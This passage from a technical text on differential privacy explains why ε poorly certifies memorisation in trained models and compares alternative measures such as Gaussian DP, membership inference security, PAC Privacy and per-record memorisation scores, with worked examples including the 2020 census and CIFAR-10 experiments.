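Higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches were each associated with more memorisation. On the Enron emails, the estimated effect of the learning rate was about four times that of the batch size. Developers often make these changes to improve accuracy at a fixed ε, so some of the accuracy they gain comes with extra memorisation that ε does not reflect. For a fixed amount of computation, however, larger batches and fewer steps reduced memorisation.

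Hu and colleagues conclude that ε cannot be used to certify a model trained with DP-SGD. Suppose a regulator tests one model with ε = 8, finds little memorisation and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. Another model with ε = 8, or even ε = 4, could memorise far more than the tested one. When a designer releases a single number with Laplace noise, the noise scale determines both ε and the risk, so this problem does not arise.

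### What ε promises

A good reply to this criticism is that ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result in the worst case, and was never a forecast of typical memorisation. At ε = 8, a membership guess can be up to 99.97% accurate when the record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, so a model that reveals almost everything and one that reveals nothing can both comply. A smaller ε leaves less room for models to differ in how much they leak, which fits the finding that the spread grew with ε.

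The secrets also appeared in more than one record. On average, an author's genre appeared in 3.65 of the 20 original records about that author, or about 15 records including paraphrases. By the group rule, ε = 8 for one record becomes ε = 120 for 15 records. The rarest Enron secret appeared in 24 emails and the most common in 925, so even ε = 1 for one email becomes ε = 24 for the rarest secret. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the repetition but argue that it matters less in a comparison between models.

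They found the same pattern when they used each model's most exposed secret instead of averaging over secrets. They conclude that the gap is between differential privacy's promise to prevent re-identification and what they measured.

The models were also trained on shuffled batches, but their ε was calculated for Poisson subsampling. The difference between the calculated and true ε can depend on the batch size and the noise, so models with the same calculated ε may have had different true values.

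The reply explains the result but does not help the regulator. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no choice of settings can raise the accuracy of a balanced guess about one record above 52.5%, so the proof is enough to certify the model. At ε = 8 the proof rules out very little, so the regulator has to test the particular model. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar view from a panel of 13 privacy specialists on synthetic data, which are artificial records generated by a model of real ones. The panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero, and that differentially private synthetic data need the same tests as any other synthetic data.

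It is still unclear why the models differ so much. The proof for DP-SGD covers an observer who sees every step, so the final models may have different true values of ε, all lower than the one proved for them. Hu and colleagues audited the models and got different estimates of ε, but these barely correlated with memorisation (−0.13). The audit may have been too weak, or memorisation may depend on something other than ε.

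They also suggest that the training runs may have different privacy profiles. They calculated the profiles of three runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps, each with enough noise to give ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so the three curves cross at that point. At a smaller δ, the longest run has the smallest ε, and at a larger δ it has the largest.

### What one (ε, δ) pair leaves out

Even simple procedures with the same ε and δ can give attackers very different chances. A Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 has ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and so does randomised response if people tell the truth 98.8% of the time. When members and non-members are equally likely, an attacker's best guess is right 69% of the time against the Gaussian mechanism and 98.8% against randomised response. If the attacker may wrongly label only 1% of non-members as members, the highest true positive rates are 9% and 80%, respectively.

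With randomised response, every answer changes the odds by a factor of e^4.38, or about 80. With Gaussian noise, results that revealing come up only about once in 20,000 runs. Someone who knows only ε and δ has to allow for the worse case.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych et al., 2025) shows the same problem for an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. At a false positive rate of 10%, the full guarantee limits an attack's true positive rate to 61%, while the ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone would allow 99.95%.

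Values of ε at different δ are not comparable either. In one of their examples, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because its μ is lower (1.26 versus 1.31). Designers usually choose δ based on dataset size, so this problem affects most comparisons between datasets.

The accounting method also affects how much a learner leaks at a given ε. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, point out that a tighter analysis lets a designer add less noise for the same ε, which means less privacy. In the earlier example of 100 counts with a total ε of 1, the average error per count was 100 with the simple sum and 49 with Steinke's formula. A designer could correctly report ε = 1 for both releases, but could also use Steinke's formula to report an ε below 0.5 for the noisier one.

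### How private was the 2020 census?

The published ε for the 2020 census redistricting data is 19.61 (see the first section). At a false positive rate of 1%, that guarantee limits attackers as much as a pure ε of 4.25, which Terada and colleagues call the operationally equivalent ε.

To calculate it, choose a false positive rate α and find the highest true positive rate β that the guarantee allows. Then find the smallest ε at which pure differential privacy would also allow β. This is the larger of

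ln(β/α) and ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

The expression ln(β/α) comes from the limit on correct "member" guesses, and ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)) comes from the limit on correct "non-member" guesses. For the census, β is 69.8% at α = 1%, which gives ln(69.8) ≈ 4.25. At α = 10%, β is 96.2%, and the limit on "member" guesses gives only 2.26, but the limit on "non-member" guesses gives 3.18.

The table shows how the limits change with what a reader knows about the census noise. The middle columns use only ρ = 2.63, the total in concentrated differential privacy. The last two also use the noise's approximately Gaussian distribution.

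| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, from ε = 19.61 | Highest true positive rate, from ρ | Equivalent ε | True positive rate, Gaussian noise | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | above 99.999% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% | 3.89 |
| 5% | above 99.999% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% | 2.70 |
| 10% | above 99.999% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% | 2.13 |

The Gaussian figures are approximate because the Census Bureau added whole-number noise. But Terada and colleagues note that the figures agree to two decimal places with a simulation in a 2022 Census Bureau working paper.

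The choice of reporting format therefore made a moderate guarantee look almost worthless. The guarantee is still not strong, since in the worst case an attacker could identify about half of the members while misidentifying only 1% of non-members as members. The equivalent ε also does not describe the guarantee at other false positive rates. The census does not satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = 4.25, so adding 4.25 to the ε of another release does not give a valid total.

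### When ε reverses a ranking

Converting to ε can also make the wrong mechanism look more private. Terada and colleagues compare Laplace noise of scale 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation √2, for a single number with sensitivity 1. Both have variance 2, so the published numbers are equally accurate by that measure. The table shows the best an attacker can do against each.

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, Laplace | Highest true positive rate, Gaussian |
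|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% |

Laplace noise protects better against an attacker who can tolerate few false positives, and Gaussian noise protects better against one who can tolerate many, so neither is more private overall. But the usual conversion gives ε = 1 for Laplace noise and ε = 4.49 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for Gaussian noise, which makes Laplace noise look far more private at every false positive rate.

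Converting both to Gaussian differential privacy reverses the ranking. The smallest valid μ is 1.03 for Laplace noise and 0.71 for Gaussian noise. The conversion overstates the Laplace mechanism's leakage, because the Gaussian curve has to lie above the mechanism's true curve everywhere.

The choice of format also affects comparisons of accuracy. Suppose a designer compares the two kinds of noise at "the same privacy" by requiring ε = 1 for both, with δ = 10⁻⁹ for the Gaussian mechanism. According to the conversion table in Gomez and colleagues, μ must then be about 0.18, so the Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 5.6, four times that of the Laplace noise. The designer would conclude that Laplace noise is much more accurate, although part of the difference comes from the conversion.

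### What should developers report?

The most complete report would give the whole privacy profile, or the equivalent curve of the highest true positive rate an attack can reach at each false positive rate. Privacy accountants can already compute these curves for DP-SGD. But a curve is harder to interpret and compare than a number, as the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its 2025 guidance.

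Gomez and colleagues propose reporting a single μ. A developer computes the whole curve and finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never shows more privacy than the true one. Values of μ can be compared across datasets, and μ = 1 always means an attacker can find at most 9.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

For DP-SGD the fit is often very close. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues suggest that μ overstates an attacker's advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) by at most two percentage points when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's noise multiplier is 0.614, so the rule doesn't cover it and its developers would have to check the fit.

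A developer who knows only one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero cannot calculate μ, because the pair allows a procedure that publishes a record with probability δ, and no finite μ does. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available alongside the usual ε.

Terada and colleagues prefer to use the familiar ε scale. Their template for the census gives equivalent ε values from 2.93 to 4.25 for false positive rates between 1% and 10%. They also state that the guarantee rules out an attack with no false positives, and they include the original ρ so that others can combine the guarantee with those of later releases.

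None of these numbers shows what the guarantee protects. The census guarantee, for example, compares datasets that differ by the replacement of one record, but it covers only pairs that agree on the figures the Bureau published without noise, including each state's total population. Hu and colleagues add that even a full curve does not reflect the learning rate, which affected memorisation most in their experiments.

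Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts about what a standard privacy label, like the nutrition label on food, should contain. Seven said that people often overlook the unit of privacy. One noted that a company may claim to protect each user when it only protects each device, which is weaker for anyone with several devices. The experts also wanted labels to include the mechanism, the accuracy of the results, who handles the raw data, and the results of attacks. Most favoured a summary for the public, with technical details such as clipping thresholds in a second layer.

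The experts agreed less about acceptable values. Their suggestions for ε ranged from 0.001 to 20, and several preferred at most 4. One suggested 1/√n for δ, which is far too large because a learner can meet that condition and still publish √n records in full (see the section on stability).

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant for organisations that have to judge other people's claims, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The 2023 draft has a pyramid with ε as the small block at the top and exposure during data collection as the large block at the base. A small ε for a published model does not protect patients if someone steals the raw records from the hospital.

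The figures on a label should also be consistent with each other. *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, a sample label published online, lists ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁷ and ρ = 3.85, with one user's data from one day as the privacy unit. These values are presumably placeholders, but the standard formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives an ε of about 19.6 for that ρ and δ, not 2.

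## What can be measured about an arbitrary learner instead?

A hospital that trained its model without a privacy method has no ε to report. It can still measure how much its learner reveals about its training data if it makes assumptions about the data or the attacker. Membership inference security (MIS) scores a learner by how well the best possible membership attack performs against it. PAC Privacy limits what an attacker can infer about the data, whatever the attacker is trying to find out. Memorisation scores show how strongly a model's prediction for one record depends on having trained on it. Each measure gives up part of differential privacy's worst-case guarantee in return for a more informative number.

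### Membership inference security

Aubinais and colleagues define MIS through a game. An experimenter draws n records independently from a population, trains a model on them and tosses a coin. Heads means that the attacker gets a random training record, and tails means a fresh record from the population. The attacker sees the model and the record, may know the learner and the population, and guesses "member" or "non-member". The full definition allows a biased coin and can give more weight to finding members. With a fair coin and equal weights, it is

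MIS = 2(1 − a),

where a is the highest chance of a correct guess that any attack can reach. If no attack beats guessing, a is 1/2 and the learner scores 1. If some attack is always right, the learner scores 0.

Nobody can try every attack, so Aubinais and colleagues express a as a distance between two probability distributions. One is the distribution of the model together with one of its training records, (θ, z₁), and the other is that of the model with a fresh record, (θ, z₀). An attack amounts to a set B of pairs for which the attacker says "member". Its true positive rate is Pr[(θ, z₁) ∈ B] and its false positive rate is Pr[(θ, z₀) ∈ B]. The largest possible difference between these rates, over all sets B, is the total variation distance Δ between the distributions. The chance of a correct guess is one half plus half this difference, so

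MIS = 1 − Δ.

We can calculate the same Δ record by record. For each record z, we measure the distance between the distribution of models that the learner produces from random datasets and the distribution it produces from random datasets that contain z. Δ is the average of this distance over the population.

### Learners that score 0

Overfitting leads to a low score. Suppose the attacker says "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is at most some threshold t. Counting this attack's mistakes gives

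MIS ≤ Pr[training loss > t] + Pr[fresh loss ≤ t].

If 99% of training records and only 1% of fresh records have a loss below t, the score is at most 0.02.

Linear regression with more features than records is an extreme case. It fits every training label exactly, while a fresh label with continuous noise has no chance of matching the model's prediction exactly. The attack is always right, so the score is 0. Aubinais and colleagues found nearly the same thing with a small neural network trained to fit a noisy sine curve. After 2,500 steps, every training record had a loss below 10⁻⁶, and almost no fresh records did.

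The argument relies on labels that are precise numbers. A classifier that labels all its training records correctly will also label many fresh records correctly, so a correct label does not show that a record was in the training set. Aubinais and colleagues extend the result to classification only for a special kind of two-layer network.

### Learners that approach 1

Linear regression behaves very differently when it has fewer features than records, because its weights then depend on the data only through averages, such as the average product of two features. For learners that are functions of a fixed number of averages, Aubinais and colleagues prove that 1 − MIS is at most a constant divided by √n. The main conditions are that the averaged quantities vary continuously and do not take extreme values too often. For example, the exact average of 10,000 normal values scores 0.997.

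The constant can be large. If the learner publishes the exact averages of d independent normal features, 1 − MIS is about 0.4√(d/n) when d is large but well below n. A score of 0.99 then requires about 1,600 records per feature. With 5,000 features and 1,000 people, an attacker guesses correctly 87% of the time, and the score is 0.26.

When the data are discrete, even the leakiest learner approaches 1. Suppose each patient belongs to one of K equally likely types, defined by age group, sex and postcode. Aubinais and colleagues' bound for any learner becomes

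1 − MIS ≤ ½√((K − 1)/n).

With 1,000 types and 100,000 patients, this is 0.05, even if the learner publishes its whole dataset. The attacker sees every record, but about 100 patients share each type, so finding a record of Jane's type is only weak evidence that she is in the dataset.

Designers can use this by making their data coarser. Aubinais and colleagues grouped similar images of handwritten digits before training a classifier. With 10,000 images, accuracy fell from 99.4% to between 97.1% and 98.4%, depending on the grouping, while the bound on 1 − MIS was between 0.02 and 0.05.

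### What a high MIS can hide

The limit on balanced guesses from the first section implies that a learner with pure differential privacy for replaced records has an MIS of at least 2/(1 + e^ε). This minimum is 0.95 at ε = 0.1, 0.54 at ε = 1 and 0.0007 at ε = 8.

The score depends on the population, and it assumes that records are independent, which is false for records from relatives or several records from one patient. It is also an average over people. Suppose a learner publishes one in every 1,000 of its training records, chosen at random, and the records are detailed enough to be unique. An attacker can recognise only those records, so Δ is 0.001 and the MIS is 0.999. In a dataset of 100,000 patients, this learner exposes 100 people completely, yet it scores higher than a learner that releases the exact average of 10,000 numbers.

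Aubinais and colleagues point out that the population can include outliers, since the theorem makes no assumption about the population's distribution. But outliers count only in proportion to how common they are.

### Estimating MIS

For most learners, nobody has a formula for Δ. A tester can train many models and then train a classifier to distinguish pairs of a model and a member from pairs of a model and a non-member. The classifier is only one attack, so its success puts an upper limit on MIS. As in auditing, a better attack could still show that the learner is less secure.

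Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2026), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, propose a measure that takes less computation, for one kind of learner. Quantised models store their weights at low precision to save memory, so there are only finitely many possible models. If the learner picks the one with the lowest average loss, one record can affect the choice only when two candidates are almost tied.

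The indicator r measures how clearly the best candidate outperforms the others. For each other candidate, let g be the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the best candidate's, and let s be the standard deviation, across records, of the difference between their losses. Then r is the smallest value of g²/(2s²). Under assumptions about how the gaps g shrink as the number of records n grows, 1 − MIS falls roughly as fast as e^(−rn), or faster. If the candidate with the smallest value has g = 0.01 and s = 0.1, then r is 0.005, and with 10,000 records e^(−rn) is about 10⁻²². If g is 0.001 instead, e^(−rn) is about 0.6, which gives little assurance.

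A model with d one-bit weights has 2^d possible versions, too many to check. The estimates therefore use only quantised versions of the models produced during training, since these are likely to have low loss. They ranked quantisation methods much as the classifier approach did on synthetic data, but they do not give the MIS of any particular learner.

### PAC Privacy

An attacker may want to know more than whether Jane Smith's record was in the data. Xiao and Devadas designed PAC Privacy to cover whatever the attacker wants to learn. The name comes from "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when learning is possible, which they use to describe when an attacker cannot learn.

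In this game, a data holder draws a dataset X from a known distribution and publishes M(X), the output of a mechanism M. The attacker knows the distribution and the mechanism, has unlimited computing power and tries to infer something about X. A criterion fixed in advance defines success, for example guessing Jane's age to within a year or naming most of the people in the data. The mechanism is private for that criterion if no attacker can succeed with more than a stated probability.

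Let p be the attacker's best chance of success before seeing the output and q the chance afterwards. Xiao and Devadas prove that

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ I(X; M(X)),

where I is the mutual information between the dataset and the output, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The same I limits every possible attack, because the criterion affects only p. With I = 1, an attacker who had a 1% chance of identifying a record can raise it to at most 36%.

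For a balanced membership guess, where p is 50%, the limits are:

| Mutual information, in nats | Highest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |

A limit of 1 nat therefore still allows certainty about Jane's membership, because publishing whether she is in the data, and nothing else, uses only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The limit is much more useful for a typical person. If people enter the dataset independently, the amounts revealed about each person add up to at most I. With 60,000 people and a limit of 1 nat, the average share is at most 0.000017 nats, and a balanced guess about a person with that share is right at most 50.3% of the time. As with MIS, this figure is for the average person, and someone like Jane can be far more exposed.

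### Measuring leakage by simulation

Mutual information is very hard to estimate directly. Xiao and Devadas avoid this by adding Gaussian noise to the output. If a learner's output is a single number with standard deviation s across random datasets, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

I ≤ ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²).

For an output with many numbers, their method works as follows:

1. Draw many datasets from the distribution and run the learner on each one.
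2. Measure how much the outputs vary in each direction.
3. Add noise in each direction, with more noise where the outputs vary more.
4. Add a small safety margin in case the simulated runs understate the variation.

Noise fitted to how the outputs vary can be much smaller. Suppose a model has 100 weights, one of which varies with a standard deviation of 1 and each of the others with 0.01. To keep I below 0.5, fitted noise needs a typical length of about 2, before the safety margin. Noise of equal size in every direction would need a typical length of about 10 under the simpler version of the bound.

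Xiao and Devadas tested the method on a three-layer network trained on a random half of 70,000 images to classify handwritten digits. Noise of length 3.7 across its 24,790 weights kept I below 1 nat and lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

In another test, they published the average of a random half of 60,000 colour images. To meet the same limit of 1 nat, their method needed noise of length 0.28, while a worst-case analysis needed 17.7. This comparison makes differential privacy look more wasteful than it is, because the larger noise also gives every person in every dataset a very strong guarantee, which the smaller noise does not. The worst-case analysis used concentrated differential privacy with ρ = 1/60,000, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.03 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

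No test can verify ε, but simulation works for mutual information, partly because it is an average, so very rare outputs contribute little to it. The added noise and an assumed limit on output size also help. However, the proof can require many runs. For a learner with random choices and outputs of length at most 1, a safety margin of 0.1 requires about 3,700 pairs of simulated datasets for 99% confidence. If mutual information is limited to 1 nat, that margin alone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 to every weight. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.022 requires about 37 million pairs.

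### Where the uncertainty comes from

A hospital rarely knows the distribution of its patients' records, so Xiao and Devadas treat the records it holds as a fixed pool and train on a random half. The attacker may know the whole pool, and the secret is which half the hospital used. This replaces an assumption about patients with randomness that the hospital controls, but it gives up half the training data.

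The guarantee then covers only which half of the pool was chosen. For the earlier learner that outputs the largest debt in its data, if nobody in the pool has debts, every simulated output is 0, and the method adds only the noise from the safety margin. If the pool includes Jane, who owes a million dollars, about half the simulated outputs are a million, and the method adds noise in the hundreds of thousands. An outsider who sees a published figure of 300,000 can therefore infer that someone in the pool has a huge debt. PAC Privacy does not count this as a leak, because it assumes that the attacker already knows the pool.

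Differential privacy implies PAC Privacy under some assumptions. A learner with pure differential privacy reveals at most ε²n²/2 nats about n records, or nε²/2 if the records are independent. With ε = 0.1 and 100,000 records, these limits are 50 million and 500 nats. The second limit averages 0.005 nats per record, so an attacker who starts with even odds can guess correctly at most 55% of the time. The attacker must also be uncertain to begin with, since no mechanism can hide what the attacker already knows.

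PAC Privacy does not imply differential privacy. For example, the exact average of n normally distributed values has no finite ε, but it reveals only ½ ln(n/(n − 1)) nats about any one of them, or about 0.00005 nats when n is 10,000.

### Repeated releases under PAC Privacy

Xiao and Devadas prove that if several releases use independent randomness, the limits from their simulation method add up. Simulating the releases together can reduce the noise. For two sets of averages from 100 patients' records, with a total limit of 1 nat, the noise had length 7.32 when they analysed the releases separately and 4.57 when they analysed them together.

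Adding up the leakage of separate releases can underestimate the total when the releases share randomness. For example, one release might publish a record scrambled with a random key, and another might publish the key. Neither release reveals anything about the record alone, but together they reveal it.

Another problem is that the method can add too little noise when an attacker chooses questions after seeing earlier answers. Suppose the secret is which of 1,000 subsets of the data the learner uses, and the answer to a question is 1 for one subset and 0 for the others. At the start, the answer has a standard deviation of 0.03 across the subsets, so the method adds little noise. If earlier answers have narrowed the possibilities to that subset and one other, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the noise would have to be 16 times larger.

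*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) handles this by updating the probability of each subset after every answer and fitting the noise for the next answer to the updated probabilities. The per-answer limits then add up even if the attacker adapts. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) builds the same approach into a database, using subsets that each person has a 50% chance of being in. After 70 answers at 0.01 nats each, the total limit no longer rules out certainty about one person's membership.

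*Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) instead measures the uncertainty the attacker still has after seeing the output, because the Gaussian formula can greatly overstate leakage. For example, an output equally likely to be 1 or −1 can reveal at most 0.69 nats, but with added noise of standard deviation 0.1 the formula gives 2.3. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies the method to text generated one token at a time and fits the noise to how much an ensemble of models disagrees.

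### Memorisation scores for single records

Feldman, whose argument about rare cases came up earlier, also defined a score for a single record. For a record with features x and label y in a dataset D, the memorisation score is

Pr[a model trained on D predicts y for x] − Pr[a model trained on D without the record predicts y for x].

A typical record scores close to 0, because the model would get it right without training on it. A record that the model gets right only after training on it scores close to 1.

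*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) shows that pure differential privacy limits every score to 1 − e^(−ε). If the two probabilities are P and P′, the definition gives P′ ≥ e^(−ε)P, so P − P′ is at most (1 − e^(−ε))P, and P is at most 1. The limit is 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.63 at ε = 1. The sharper limit from the section on stability is 0.46 at ε = 1.

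The score is also the advantage of a simple attack that classifies a record as a member of the training set whenever the model predicts its label correctly. A high score therefore proves that the record is exposed, but a record with a low score can be exposed too. For example, the learner from the section on stability, which stores its training data in extra parameters, can have a score of 0 for every record.

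To estimate the scores, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data. Each model helps estimate every record's score, because each record was in the training data of some models but not others. With 1,000 models, each trained on 70% of the data, the standard error of a score can reach 3.5 percentage points.

Input loss curvature can stand in for the memorisation score and takes about a thousandth of the computation, because one trained model can be enough. It measures how sharply the loss bends when a record's features change slightly. Ravikumar and colleagues prove that the memorisation score is at most a multiple of the expected curvature plus a constant. But the constant includes a term of about four times the number of records multiplied by the generalisation gap. With 50,000 records, a gap of 0.01 and a loss between 0 and 1, that term is about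 2,000, so the bound does not constrain a score that cannot exceed 1.

The evidence for curvature is therefore mainly experimental. Ravikumar and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between curvature and memorisation in two image datasets, but they averaged over 1,000 models for one dataset and 100 for the other. They also sorted the images into 50 groups and plotted the highest curvature in each, which is less informative about individual images. The relationship was weaker at the extremes, which include the most exposed records. Curvature from one model may still help a hospital decide which records to check first, but it does not put a limit on anyone's risk.

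### Why removing exposed records does not solve the problem

Per-record scores might let a developer avoid the problem with averages by finding the most exposed people, removing their records and training again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tried this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data and attacked each image by comparing a model's confidence on it with that of models trained with and without it. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment.

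| Images under attack | True positive rate at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The other 45,000, before removal | 0.1% |
| The other 45,000, after removal and retraining | 0.6% |

Removing the exposed images cut the attack's success by a factor of only about 2.5, instead of the expected 15. Some images that had been safe became easy to attack.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Measurement noise was tiny, as two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The removal had not just freed space in the model to memorise other images either, because replacing the exposed images with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled ones did not undo the effect.

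The likely cause is that unusual records hide other unusual records that resemble them. Carlini and colleagues chose ten images that had become much more exposed. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the attack's average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80, and removing only the 25 most influential images for each one raised it by 0.22. A patient with a rare condition may likewise be harder to detect when the data include a few similar patients.

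A per-record score can therefore change when other people's records are removed. If the most exposed patients ask a hospital to delete their records and the hospital retrains its model, the new model may expose patients whom an earlier check had found to be safe. An attacker could request the deletion of chosen records to make someone else easier to detect. As long as the hospital accounts for the extra training run, differential privacy still limits everyone's exposure after such deletions, because its guarantee covers every dataset.

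### How the measures compare

| | Differential privacy | MIS | PAC Privacy | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Every record in every dataset | The average record from one population | The dataset as a whole, drawn from one distribution | One record in one dataset |
| What the attacker may know | All the other records | The population and the learner | The distribution and the learner | All the other records, but sees only one prediction |
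| Several releases | Guarantees add up | No general rule | Limits add up if the noise accounts for earlier answers | No general rule |
| Post-processing | Cannot weaken it | Cannot lower the score | Cannot increase the leakage | May reveal more than the score shows |
| How to find it | Proof about the learner | Formula for simple learners, otherwise attacks | Simulated runs, with added noise | Many models, with and without the record |

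MIS has no composition rule, so a hospital that uses it has to assess everything it publishes as a single release, including statistics it has already published. The exact average of one normally distributed feature for 1,000 people has an MIS of 0.99, so each of 5,000 such averages looks safe when assessed separately, but together they have an MIS of 0.26.
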